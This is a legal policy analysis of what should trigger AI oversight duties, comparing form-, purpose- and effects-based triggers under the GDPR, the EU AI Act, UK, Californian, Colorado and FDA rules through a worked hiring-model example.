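# Should AI oversight duties attach to system architecture or to real-world consequences?

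## What a trigger decides, and the kinds on offer

Governments have begun to impose oversight duties on companies and agencies that build or use artificial intelligence. An employer may have to warn applicants that software will help judge them, keep records of how that software works, let a person reconsider its results, or report accidents to a regulator. No legislature wants these duties to apply to all software, since even spell-checkers and spam filters process information about people. Each law therefore needs a trigger, which is the test that decides whether an oversight duty applies to a system or decision.

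Legislators disagree about what should trigger oversight duties. Some triggers concern a system's architecture, such as whether a person takes part in the decision or how much computing power went into training the model. Others concern what people use the system for and what happens to the people it affects. A regulator can often check architecture from paperwork. Consequences are harder to check, but they are usually what worried legislators.

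### Trigger, duty and liability

Arguments about AI laws often fail to separate who the law covers, what those people must do, and who pays when something goes wrong. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which governs decisions made from 1 January 2027, separates these questions unusually clearly. The bill concerns "automated decision-making technology", roughly any software that turns personal data into scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output for use in a decision about an individual. Its duties are triggered only when this technology is "used to materially influence a consequential decision", meaning a decision about a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services.

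A business that meets the trigger must tell people about the system before using it on them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision, which the business must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The business must also keep records for at least three years. It can breach these duties without having harmed anybody.

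The bill covers liability for harm in a separate section. Someone who alleges discrimination relies on the state's existing anti-discrimination law, and fault is divided between the developer (who built the system) and the deployer (who used it) according to their share in the violation. Giving every required notice is not a defence. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and the bill creates no new right for individuals to sue.

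A legislature can change the duties and leave the trigger roughly where it was. Colorado did something close to this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) reports that the state's 2024 statute and its 2026 replacement both dealt with systems that make consequential decisions, but the replacement removed the duties on impact assessment and algorithmic discrimination while keeping disclosure. When an AI law seems too burdensome, the problem may be the trigger or the duties. If the law covers the right systems but requires too much of them, it is better to reduce the duties than to narrow the trigger.

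Human involvement is a particular problem for drafters because it can either help determine whether a law applies or be something the law requires. In European data protection law, a person's absence helps trigger the protection. In the EU AI Act, the Union's general statute on AI, human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system counts as "high-risk"; the European Commission lists it alongside risk assessment, activity logging and detailed documentation. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that these roles are structurally different. Lawyers widely read the data protection rule as calling for a person whose contribution is necessary to reach the decision. The AI Act's oversight duty calls for someone who can step in and correct a process that would otherwise run without them, and who has the capacity to do it well. A drafter who writes "human in the loop"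 into a bill has to decide whether a person's presence exempts a system from the law or is required of systems the law already covers.

### Three kinds of trigger

A form-based trigger depends on how a system is built or arranged. The best-known wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". Training compute can also serve as a form-based trigger. Under the AI Act, as Darapaneni and colleagues explain, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its developer then owes extra duties such as adversarial testing and incident reporting. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, which applies without any finding about the model's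 effects on people.

A purpose-based trigger depends on a system's intended use. *Annex III* of the EU AI Act lists such uses in eight areas, from border control to exam monitoring. Its entry on hiring covers systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons". That phrase sets no condition on the recruiter's role or the size of the model.

An effects-based trigger depends on what a system does, or is likely to do, to people or the world. Incident reporting is an oversight duty with this kind of trigger. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, requires large developers to report critical incidents, so the duty to report arises only when one occurs. Illinois's amended Human Rights Act is a less pure example. *Illinois Anti-Discrimination Law to Address AI Goes Into Effect* (National Law Review, 2025) quotes its ban on employers using AI that "has the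 effect of subjecting employees to discrimination". That phrase defines forbidden conduct, so it is closer to liability than to oversight. The Illinois oversight duty is a separate requirement to notify applicants that the employer uses AI (*Illinois Public Act 103-0804*, National Law Review, 2026), and an employer cannot sensibly wait for proof of discrimination before sending that notice.

Almost no statute uses only one kind of trigger. The GDPR phrase applies only where the decision also has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them, so a fully automated system that picks a listener's next song falls outside it. The AI Act starts with a list of purposes and then narrows it by effect. Under *Article 6*, in the European Commission's edition, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights,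 "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Illinois ban also depends on purpose and form. It covers hiring, promotion, discharge and other listed employment decisions, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* limits "artificial intelligence" to machine-based systems that infer their outputs from the input they receive.

Colorado's law combines all three kinds of trigger. Its list of consequential decisions is purpose-based, and its exclusion for spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning is form-based. The phrase "materially influence" is harder to classify. A system meets this test when its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. This is an effect on the decision rather than on the person, and a system can influence many decisions without making any of them worse.

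The three labels therefore suit phrases better than whole statutes. How the drafter connects the phrases also matters. When "and" joins two conditions, the duty applies only to firms that meet both. Under the GDPR wording, for example, a decision with grave effects is not covered if a person took a real part in it.

### Rules, standards and the timing of duties

Two triggers of the same kind can differ in how much lawmakers settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis that legal scholars still use as a starting point, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a court or agency decides the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. A speed limit of 60 is a rule, and a ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. Kaplow treats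 a law's complexity as a separate matter, since a rule can run to hundreds of pages.

Rules tend to cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. Kaplow adds that if people can cheaply find out what a rule means for their plans, they are more likely to act in line with it than with a standard whose meaning will be decided later. This matters for a trigger that thousands of employers must apply to themselves, mostly without a lawyer.

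The 10^25 figure is a form-based rule and "significant risk of harm" is an effects-based standard, but triggers don't always pair up this way. Lawyers generally take "solely automated", which describes form, to mean without meaningful human involvement, and "meaningful" is a standard. A trigger that covered any hiring model whose pass rate for women fell below a fixed fraction of its pass rate for men would be an effects-based rule. Regulators can also turn standards into rules, or rules into standards, over time. The Colorado General Assembly left "materially influence" as a standard and authorised the attorney general to make it more definite with "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". American antitrust lawyers have argued for decades over a similar choice between per se rules, under which a type of conduct is illegal without proof of its effect in the case at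 hand, and the rule of reason, under which a court weighs that effect.

Duties also differ in when they fall due. The AI Act's high-risk duties come before harm, since a provider must meet them before putting the system on the market. They will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Colorado requires notice before a decision and an explanation after an adverse one. Incident reports necessarily follow the event.

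If a duty is due before anyone uses the system, an effects-based trigger has to rely on a forecast, because there are no effects yet to observe. The AI Act's exception therefore depends on the *risk* of harm. A forecast is a much less reliable basis for a legal test than a record of what happened, and the firm with the best information for making it is usually one that would rather not be covered.

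### Two ways to be wrong

Any trigger will misclassify some systems. A false positive is a system that the duty covers even though it would have done no serious harm, and a false negative is a harmful system that the trigger misses. Legal writers, including Kaplow, discuss the same problem as overinclusiveness and underinclusiveness.

The EU's hiring entry expressly covers systems that "place targeted job advertisements", while the Colorado bill excludes advertising from its definition of a consequential decision. Suppose a tool shows openings for well-paid jobs mainly to men. If that does serious harm, Colorado's trigger has produced a false negative. If the targeting is harmless, the European list has produced a false positive, unless the exception for low-risk systems applies. Neither legislature could know in advance which tools would do serious harm.

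Suppose 100 employers each use a hiring model, and 10 of the models would do serious harm. A trigger that covers 40 of the employers, including 7 of the 10 with harmful models, produces 33 false positives and 3 false negatives. A broader trigger that covers 70, including 9 of the 10, produces 61 false positives and 1 false negative. The broader trigger covers two more harmful models, but 28 more employers do unnecessary paperwork. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is, how much the paperwork costs, and whether the paperwork would have prevented the harm.

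The words "would have done" are important in the definition of a false positive. If an employer audits its model because the law requires it, finds a bias and removes it, the model then does no harm. It still wasn't a false positive, because it would have done harm without the audit. An analyst who counts every harmless covered system as a false positive will make an effective law look wasteful.

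### The hiring example

This report uses one example to compare triggers. An employer receives 10,000 job applications a year, or 40 a day over 250 working days. A model gives each one a score and a proposed result, either advance or reject. A recruiter sees every score and confirms or changes the result before the applicant hears anything.

With a form-based trigger, the regulator looks at how the decision process is arranged. Here, a recruiter must sign off after the system scores an applicant and before a rejection letter goes out. Under the definition that Baum and Laux propose, this recruiter is a human in the loop, because a mandatory sign-off counts "however routine". They are equally clear that occupying this position does not amount to effective oversight. The recruiter may read 40 applications a day with care, or may confirm all 40 scores without reading the applications. Sign-off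 that almost never changes an outcome is nominal review, but it looks the same as careful review on an organisation chart.

Under a purpose-based trigger, the regulator looks at what the model is for, not at how diligent the recruiter is. The vendor's brochure, the contract and the employer's instructions would probably be enough to establish that purpose, and here they all show that it is hiring.

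An effects-based trigger requires the regulator to find out which applicants were turned away, whether they could have done the job, whether some groups fared worse than others with similar qualifications, and how these results compare with what the employer's recruiters would have done unaided. That takes outcome data on thousands of people, and some of it (how a rejected applicant would have performed) may not exist.

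The differences are clearest when one fact changes at a time. If the model sends the letters without the recruiter, the form changes but the purpose does not. The effects may also change, depending on what the recruiter was contributing. If the same model sorts customer complaints instead, and the same recruiter confirms each result, the purpose changes but the form does not. If retraining stops the model from marking down applicants with gaps in their work history, only the effects change.

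Four tests help in choosing among triggers for this employer and others like it. Error cost is the combined loss from false positives, such as needless audits, and false negatives, such as people wrongly turned away. Administrability is how cheaply and predictably firms, regulators and courts can tell whether the trigger is met; an employer should be able to tell whether it is covered before applications arrive. Resistance to evasion depends on how much a firm must spend to escape the trigger without changing how its applicants fare, and a firm can hire someone to click "confirm" for little money. The last test is evidence, since every trigger rests on some factual assumption that researchers can check, such as that a recruiter who sees the score will catch the model's mistakes.

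## Reading a trigger that turns on human involvement

The oldest triggers for software that judges people depend on whether a person took part in the decision. France enacted one in 1978, and most later versions keep its central idea that a machine may help to judge someone but may not do it alone. The wording has changed a good deal since, largely because "alone" is hard to define.

### From "sole basis" to "solely automated"

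Article 2 of the French data protection law of 1978, in the text published by the Sénat, contained two triggers. Courts could not rely at all on automated processing that profiled a person or their personality in a ruling that assessed that person's conduct. Administrative and private decisions could not use such processing as their *sole* basis ("pour seul fondement"), so an employer could use a computer profile as long as something else also counted.

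Article 2 covered assessments of human behaviour regardless of their consequences. Article 3 added a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against a person, even when those results were not the sole basis for a decision.

European legislators adopted a narrower version of the idea in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. The article covered decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work, but only if they had legal effects or significantly affected the person. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

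The European Commission's reasons for Article 15 fit the text badly. In the memorandum to its 1992 draft, the Commission worried that a computer's output looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. But the word "solely", read literally, excludes every decision in which a person takes part, even if that person defers to the computer.

Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive in 2018 and is still the model for laws elsewhere. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, divides Article 22's trigger into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them significantly. Hiring fairly clearly meets the last condition, since the GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human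 intervention as an example.

If all three conditions hold, the firm may go ahead only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

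Article 22 therefore uses human involvement as both a trigger and a duty. An employer that removes the recruiter and relies on the contract exception must later provide human intervention, but only to applicants who ask for it.

### What counts as taking part

The Irish Data Protection Commission's public summary, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes automated processing as processing "carried out without human intervention". Read literally, the trigger is very easy to escape, because a recruiter who clicks "confirm" has, in a sense, intervened.

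Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines on automated decisions (WP251), which their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Working Party also told firms to record in their impact assessments how much human involvement there is and at what stage it occurs. A French parliamentary document from the Assemblée nationale likewise calls for human intervention to be real and not merely formal.

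Under WP251, a regulator can no longer rely on the organisation chart alone, because a recruiter's influence shows up only in logs, interviews, training records and reversals.

Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes how a Dutch court applied the test this way when four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that it had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Nobody had heard those drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Placing the burden of proof on Uber was sensible, since the drivers could hardly have known how its review team worked.

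Reversal rates can be evidence of human involvement, but they need careful interpretation. Suppose a recruiter who had never seen the model's scores would agree with it on 95% of applicants. Over 10,000 applications, that recruiter would differ from the model about 500 times. A recruiter who sees the scores and never differs is probably not reading the applications. But one who differs 100 times may be deferring too much or may be working with a better model, and a regulator can't tell which from the count alone.

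### When the score is the decision

WP251 deals with a person who adds nothing to the decision, but it does not settle what happens when one company computes a score and another company's employee makes the decision. The EU Court of Justice considered this situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. Article 22 mattered because people subject to decisions it covers have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only produced a probability, and lenders decided what to do with it.

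The court disagreed. It held that computing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, too low a score almost always led to refusal.

The judges' main argument was that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would owe OQ no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

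In SCHUFA, the court made the trigger depend somewhat less on form and more on influence. It looked beyond whether a human was involved on the lender's side and relied on a finding about how far the lender's decisions followed the score. "Draws strongly" is also a standard in Kaplow's sense, since the court set no percentage.

It is unsettled how far the judgment applies to hiring. SCHUFA scored people for itself and sold the results, whereas a hiring vendor often processes applications on the employer's instructions, which gives it a different status under the GDPR. The court's reasoning would fit a vendor that builds its own candidate ratings and sells them to many employers. An employer that runs the model itself does both the scoring and the hiring, so there is no gap in responsibility between two companies. A regulator could still argue that the scoring step is the real decision if the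 recruiter nearly always follows it.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal kept the word "solely" but changed the contract exception and the form of the article. The existing text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, whereas the Commission's version said that decisions "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of its conditions held. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

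The change to the contract exception would matter more in practice. At present, a firm that claims automation is "necessary" for a contract must answer the objection that a person could have made the decision just as well. Under the Commission's wording, the exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

Member states at first rejected the rewrite of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February and sent to national delegations, deleted the rewrite and the recital that explained it. But by 17 April the Council presidency had proposed a compromise. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. The accompanying recital nevertheless adopts the Commission's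 main point, that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation was not the only way to take it. A further draft from the Council of the EU (2026) in May restored the words "shall have the right not to be subject to" and kept that recital.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, which it expects to do in February. Until the institutions agree on a final text, the 2016 wording of Article 22 remains the law.

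WP251 accepts that a firm with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need to fully automate its shortlisting, because reading them all would be impractical. An employer with 40 applications a day, and a recruiter who already looks at every one, would struggle to make that argument today. Under the spring drafts, having that recruiter would no longer defeat the argument. Turki reports a similar conclusion from two researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, who applied the proposed change to the Uber deactivations and found that the company would be in a stronger position.

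### British and Californian definitions

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, as *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Parliament made the change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new articles took effect in February 2026.

Article 22A puts the regulators' interpretation into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it let ministers make regulations about which cases qualify.

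The trigger is therefore much the same as before, but the duty is lighter. British firms may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data. Critics of "solely automated" usually propose widening the trigger instead.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, gives the fullest account of what a reviewer must do. Under its guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers should be actively involved rather than make a token gesture. They should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. British courts may consider SCHUFA, but it does not bind them because the EU court decided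 it after the UK left the EU.

The California Privacy Protection Agency arrived at a similar trigger after starting with a much broader one. It was drafting rules on notice, opt-outs and access to information for "automated decisionmaking technology". Its late 2023 draft covered software that made a decision or would "facilitate human decisionmaking", which could describe most office software. The November 2024 draft narrowed this to technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, meaning that the person used its output as a key factor. The agency gave the example of a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision, which fits the hiring model in this report almost exactly.

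The final rules, adopted in July 2025 after businesses objected to the cost of the broader drafts, cover only technology that will "replace or substantially replace" human decisionmaking. Technology substantially replaces a human decision when the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. For involvement to count, the reviewer must meet three conditions:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
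- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, hiring included, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

These conditions are the most useful drafting in this group because an employer can check each one for a named recruiter. It can check whether she has had training on the scores, whether she opens the application, and whether she can override the model's rejection without asking a manager. However, the conditions set no minimum time per case or rate of disagreement, so a recruiter could satisfy all of them and still agree with the model every day for a year.

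### A trigger based on what the reviewer can see

American medical device law uses human involvement differently. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the medical devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must work with medical information and offer recommendations to a health professional. It must also enable that professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the recommendation.

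The last criterion concerns the software's design and intended use, not whether a particular doctor read the explanation. The FDA's guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on, how well it performed in validation, and what relevant information was missing for the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because a clinician has no time to check its reasoning.

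The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 and made it more permissive. In 2022 the agency held that software producing one specific diagnosis or treatment falls outside the exemption. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria. The clinician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation now matters more, because there may be no alternatives on the screen to compare.

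A drafter could borrow this approach for hiring. Software would be exempt if it showed the recruiter which qualifications and gaps had moved each score and how well such scores had predicted performance, but covered if it showed only "62, reject". A vendor could determine whether its software was covered before the first sale, which is an advantage over the Californian and European tests. The weakness is that the software would remain exempt even if the recruiter ignored the explanation.

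### The recruiter under each text

The table shows whether the hiring employer meets each trigger when the model sends the letters, when a recruiter confirms every result without opening an application, and when a recruiter reads every application, understands the scores and often overrules them. The FDA row shows the result if a hiring law used the FDA's criterion.

| Trigger | No recruiter | Recruiter confirms without reading | Recruiter reads and overrules |
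| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France 1978, "sole basis" | Met, if the model profiles the applicant | Arguable | Not met |
| GDPR Article 22, with WP251 | Met | Met | Not met |
| UK Article 22A | Met | Met | Not met |
| California, final rules | Met | Met | Not met |
| California, November 2024 draft | Met | Met | Met, if the score is a key factor |
| FDA-style criterion | Met | Depends on what the software shows | Depends on what the software shows |

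As written, the modern texts address a recruiter who clicks through without careful review. Nominal review is hard to prove, though, because a firm that wanted to avoid the duties could make it look careful.

The last column shows that the third employer escapes the whole duty under the GDPR, UK and final California triggers. Suppose its model marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, and the recruiter, who reads every application, is prejudiced against them too. Human involvement is meaningful by every test above, but the applicants are no better off. Experiments on reviewers can show how often people who could correct a model do so.

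### The case for this trigger

A trigger of this kind has good practical advantages. A firm can tell whether it applies before judging anyone. Nobody had to amend "solely automated" when companies moved from simple scorecards to language models, whereas a definition built around a particular technique would have needed several rewrites by now. An extra duty also seems most likely to help when decisions are fully automated, because one faulty rule then reaches all 10,000 applicants with nobody placed to notice. These advantages are strongest when the trigger depends only on whether a human is involved at all. If it depends on whether the involvement is meaningful, it becomes much harder to apply.

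A different defence does not depend on results. A legal commentary on the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, connects the article with human dignity and refers to protecting people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". The idea owes a good deal to Kant. Judging someone's conduct or potential involves making a claim about them that they are entitled to answer, and somebody should have to take responsibility for that claim. Software that sorts applicants by their resemblance to past employees makes no such claim and bears no responsibility. On this view, an applicant whom the model rejects has been wronged even if the rejection was correct and a careful recruiter would have done the same.

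If the dignity argument is right, the absence of a person is part of the harm itself, so it makes no sense to call "solely automated" a crude proxy for bad outcomes. The argument also changes which cases count as errors. Someone who cares only about results would see a false positive when the law covers an accurate, unbiased system that rejects people without any human judgment, while someone who accepts the dignity argument would see exactly the kind of case the law should cover.

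The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that such a right has firm foundations. Human judgment is often opaque and biased too, and Huq would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A human recruiter who scans each application for three keywords in ten seconds also treats applicants as objects. A defender of the right can reply that someone can still hold the recruiter accountable. This reply has to rest on responsibility rather than understanding, because language models can now read an applicant's objection and write a reasoned answer.

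Existing law only partly reflects the dignity argument. Consent may excuse a wrong of this kind, but it is harder to see why convenience in performing a contract should, and the Omnibus drafts would make the contract exception easier to use. The 1978 French text fit the argument better because it had no contract exception and applied regardless of how much the decision mattered.

I think an applicant's claim to be judged by a person is serious enough to justify a special duty where no person judges, such as giving the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the decision. But it does not justify the exemption that usually comes with that duty, which excuses the employer from notice, record-keeping or testing once a person is involved.

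## Reading a trigger that turns on purpose, influence or effect

If a recruiter's involvement shouldn't excuse an employer from notice, record-keeping or testing, legislators need another way to decide which employers owe those duties. Most have used the software's purpose, its influence on a decision, or its effect on people. Politicians tend to call all three approaches "risk-based", but an employer needs different information for each. It can get some of that information before it buys the software, and some only after it has rejected several thousand applicants.

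### Four things a trigger can measure

Intended use is the job that someone means a system to do. The vendor knows it before the first sale.

Influence is the difference a system's output makes to a decision. It depends on the people who receive the output, so nobody can determine it from a product brochure. An employer could estimate it by having recruiters judge one batch of applications without the system's scores and a similar batch with them. The estimate may not last, since recruiters may trust the system more or less after six months of using it.

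An adverse outcome is a bad result for one person, such as a rejection letter or a refused loan. The employer or lender knows about it as soon as it decides, and nobody has to show that the decision was mistaken.

A statistical effect on a group is a difference in how groups fare that shows up only over many decisions. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply to the hiring employer in a year, and 1,000 men and 700 women advance. The women's rate of 14% is 70% of the men's rate of 20%. American federal guidelines of 1978 on employee selection generally treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, so this gap would attract attention. With only 40 applicants, the same gap could easily be chance. An employer can look for such a gap in advance by running the model on old applications, but that test leaves out the recruiter's part in the decision and assumes that next year's applicants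 will resemble last year's.

None of the women could discover the gap from her own letter. The figures also don't show which 300 women would have advanced at the men's rate, or whether the men and women had similar qualifications.

These measures often give different results. A model that scored applicants at random would show no group effect on average, even though it would turn away good applicants for no reason. A model with a lot of influence might improve a careless recruiter's decisions. This employer sends 8,300 rejections a year, and it would have to send most of them whatever software it used, because it can interview only so many people.

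### Intended use in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act attaches its high-risk duties to the uses listed in Annex III. Recruitment is a clear case, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. For harder cases, the main guide is the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026.

These guidelines are still a draft. The Commission had missed a February deadline for them, according to Duball (2026), *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The consultation closed on 23 July. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have done so, as its page offers only the draft. Even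 the final version will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider, usually the vendor, has put in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The provider must assess the intended purpose before putting the system on the market, and the European Commission says a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. This makes the trigger easy to apply, but it also gives the vendor an incentive to describe a hiring tool as something else.

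The European Commission tries to deal with this by looking at everything the vendor says about the product. If a vendor presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of its purpose. A line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them. For example, a general chatbot would be high-risk if its terms forbid hiring decisions but the vendor's website features a happy customer who uses it to rank CVs.

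Suppose the vendor does leave hiring out of all its materials, but an employer uses the chatbot to score applicants anyway. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The employer might then be responsible for the technical documentation and risk management that a specialist vendor would otherwise have supplied. That is a heavy burden for a firm that only wrote a prompt, but it means one of the two companies still has the duties.

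Under the AI Act, human involvement has "no effect on the classification" of a system, although it matters a great deal under the GDPR. The European Commission reasons that a recruiter cannot change what a system is for. A vendor therefore cannot make a CV-ranking model low-risk by requiring somebody to approve each result. If a careful recruiter reviews the results, the model could fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but still be covered by the AI Act.

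A list covers only the uses its drafters thought of. Annex III has entries for credit scoring and for life and health insurance, but none for renting a home. A model that ranks prospective tenants for a private landlord, using criteria other than creditworthiness, would probably fall outside the list, whereas Colorado's list includes residential leases. The Commission can add uses without a new statute and must review the list every year, so it can correct such omissions once someone notices them.

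### The narrow way out of the list

A system on the Annex III list can avoid the high-risk duties under Article 6(3). The provider must show that the system is intended to do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as making a drafted text clearer;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
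- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant rules.

The distinction is roughly between handling information and judging it. In the European Commission's examples, software performs a procedural task when it sorts school applications by the grade applied for, but not when it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because the label is a value judgement that will affect how someone reads the file. General background for a decision-maker counts as preparation, while a recommendation about a particular case does not. Human involvement matters to classification only when it helps to show which kind of task the system performs.

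The Commission reads the phrase "significant risk of harm" in Article 6(3) as having almost no independent force, although it looks like an effects-based trigger. It treats the four conditions as exhaustive, with "no separate or independent assessment" of whether a system is harmful. A vendor would therefore still owe the duties even if it could prove that its ranking model had never hurt anybody. The Commission also accepts that some risk might remain in a document sorter that is exempt because it meets one of the conditions.

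This reading fits the Act's wording fairly well. The article first excuses systems that pose no significant risk, then provides that this applies "where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". A vendor could argue that the conditions only illustrate a broader test, but the sentence would be an odd way to express that. The reading also makes practical sense, because most vendors would predict that their products would do no harm if that prediction were enough to exempt them.

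Hiring models face a further obstacle to exemption, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever task it performs. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's performance at work, which the employer's model does for every applicant. The European Commission applies the same rule to a tool that checks recruiters' decisions for departures from company policy. The tool loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, even though it never scores an applicant.

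A provider that relies on an exemption assesses its own system, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the duties. They can also treat a system that has been split into parts as a single system. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemptions may be narrower than many providers expect.

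Article 27 of the Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the likely impact on fundamental rights before they start using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so an ordinary private employer would not owe it. A forecast of harm seems better placed in this duty than in the trigger, because a deployer whose forecast is too optimistic still has to keep records and arrange oversight.

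### Influence and outcome in Colorado

Colorado's legislators have tried two ways of measuring influence. Their 2024 Act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in the decision, and it was *capable* of altering the outcome. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it before it applied, so nobody knows how well this test would have worked.

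Under the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must actually affect the outcome. A vendor could often have judged from a product's design whether it was capable of altering a decision, but whether it does affect decisions depends on the employer's recruiters.

It is unclear what "affects the outcome" means for a single applicant. The recruiter in the earlier example would disagree with the model about 500 times in 10,000 without seeing its scores, but now confirms every one. If an output affects an outcome only when the result would otherwise have been different, the scores affected about 500 decisions, and the employer cannot tell which. But the Colorado General Assembly wrote that an output can affect the outcome "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone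 makes the decision. Under that wording, scoring seems to be enough, so all 10,000 decisions would count.

The broader reading is much easier to apply. It also brings the test closer to a form-based one, because a regulator would only need to check whether the software produces a score that the recruiter uses. The attorney general could settle the matter by rule, perhaps with a presumption that any score shown to the recruiter before the decision affects the outcome.

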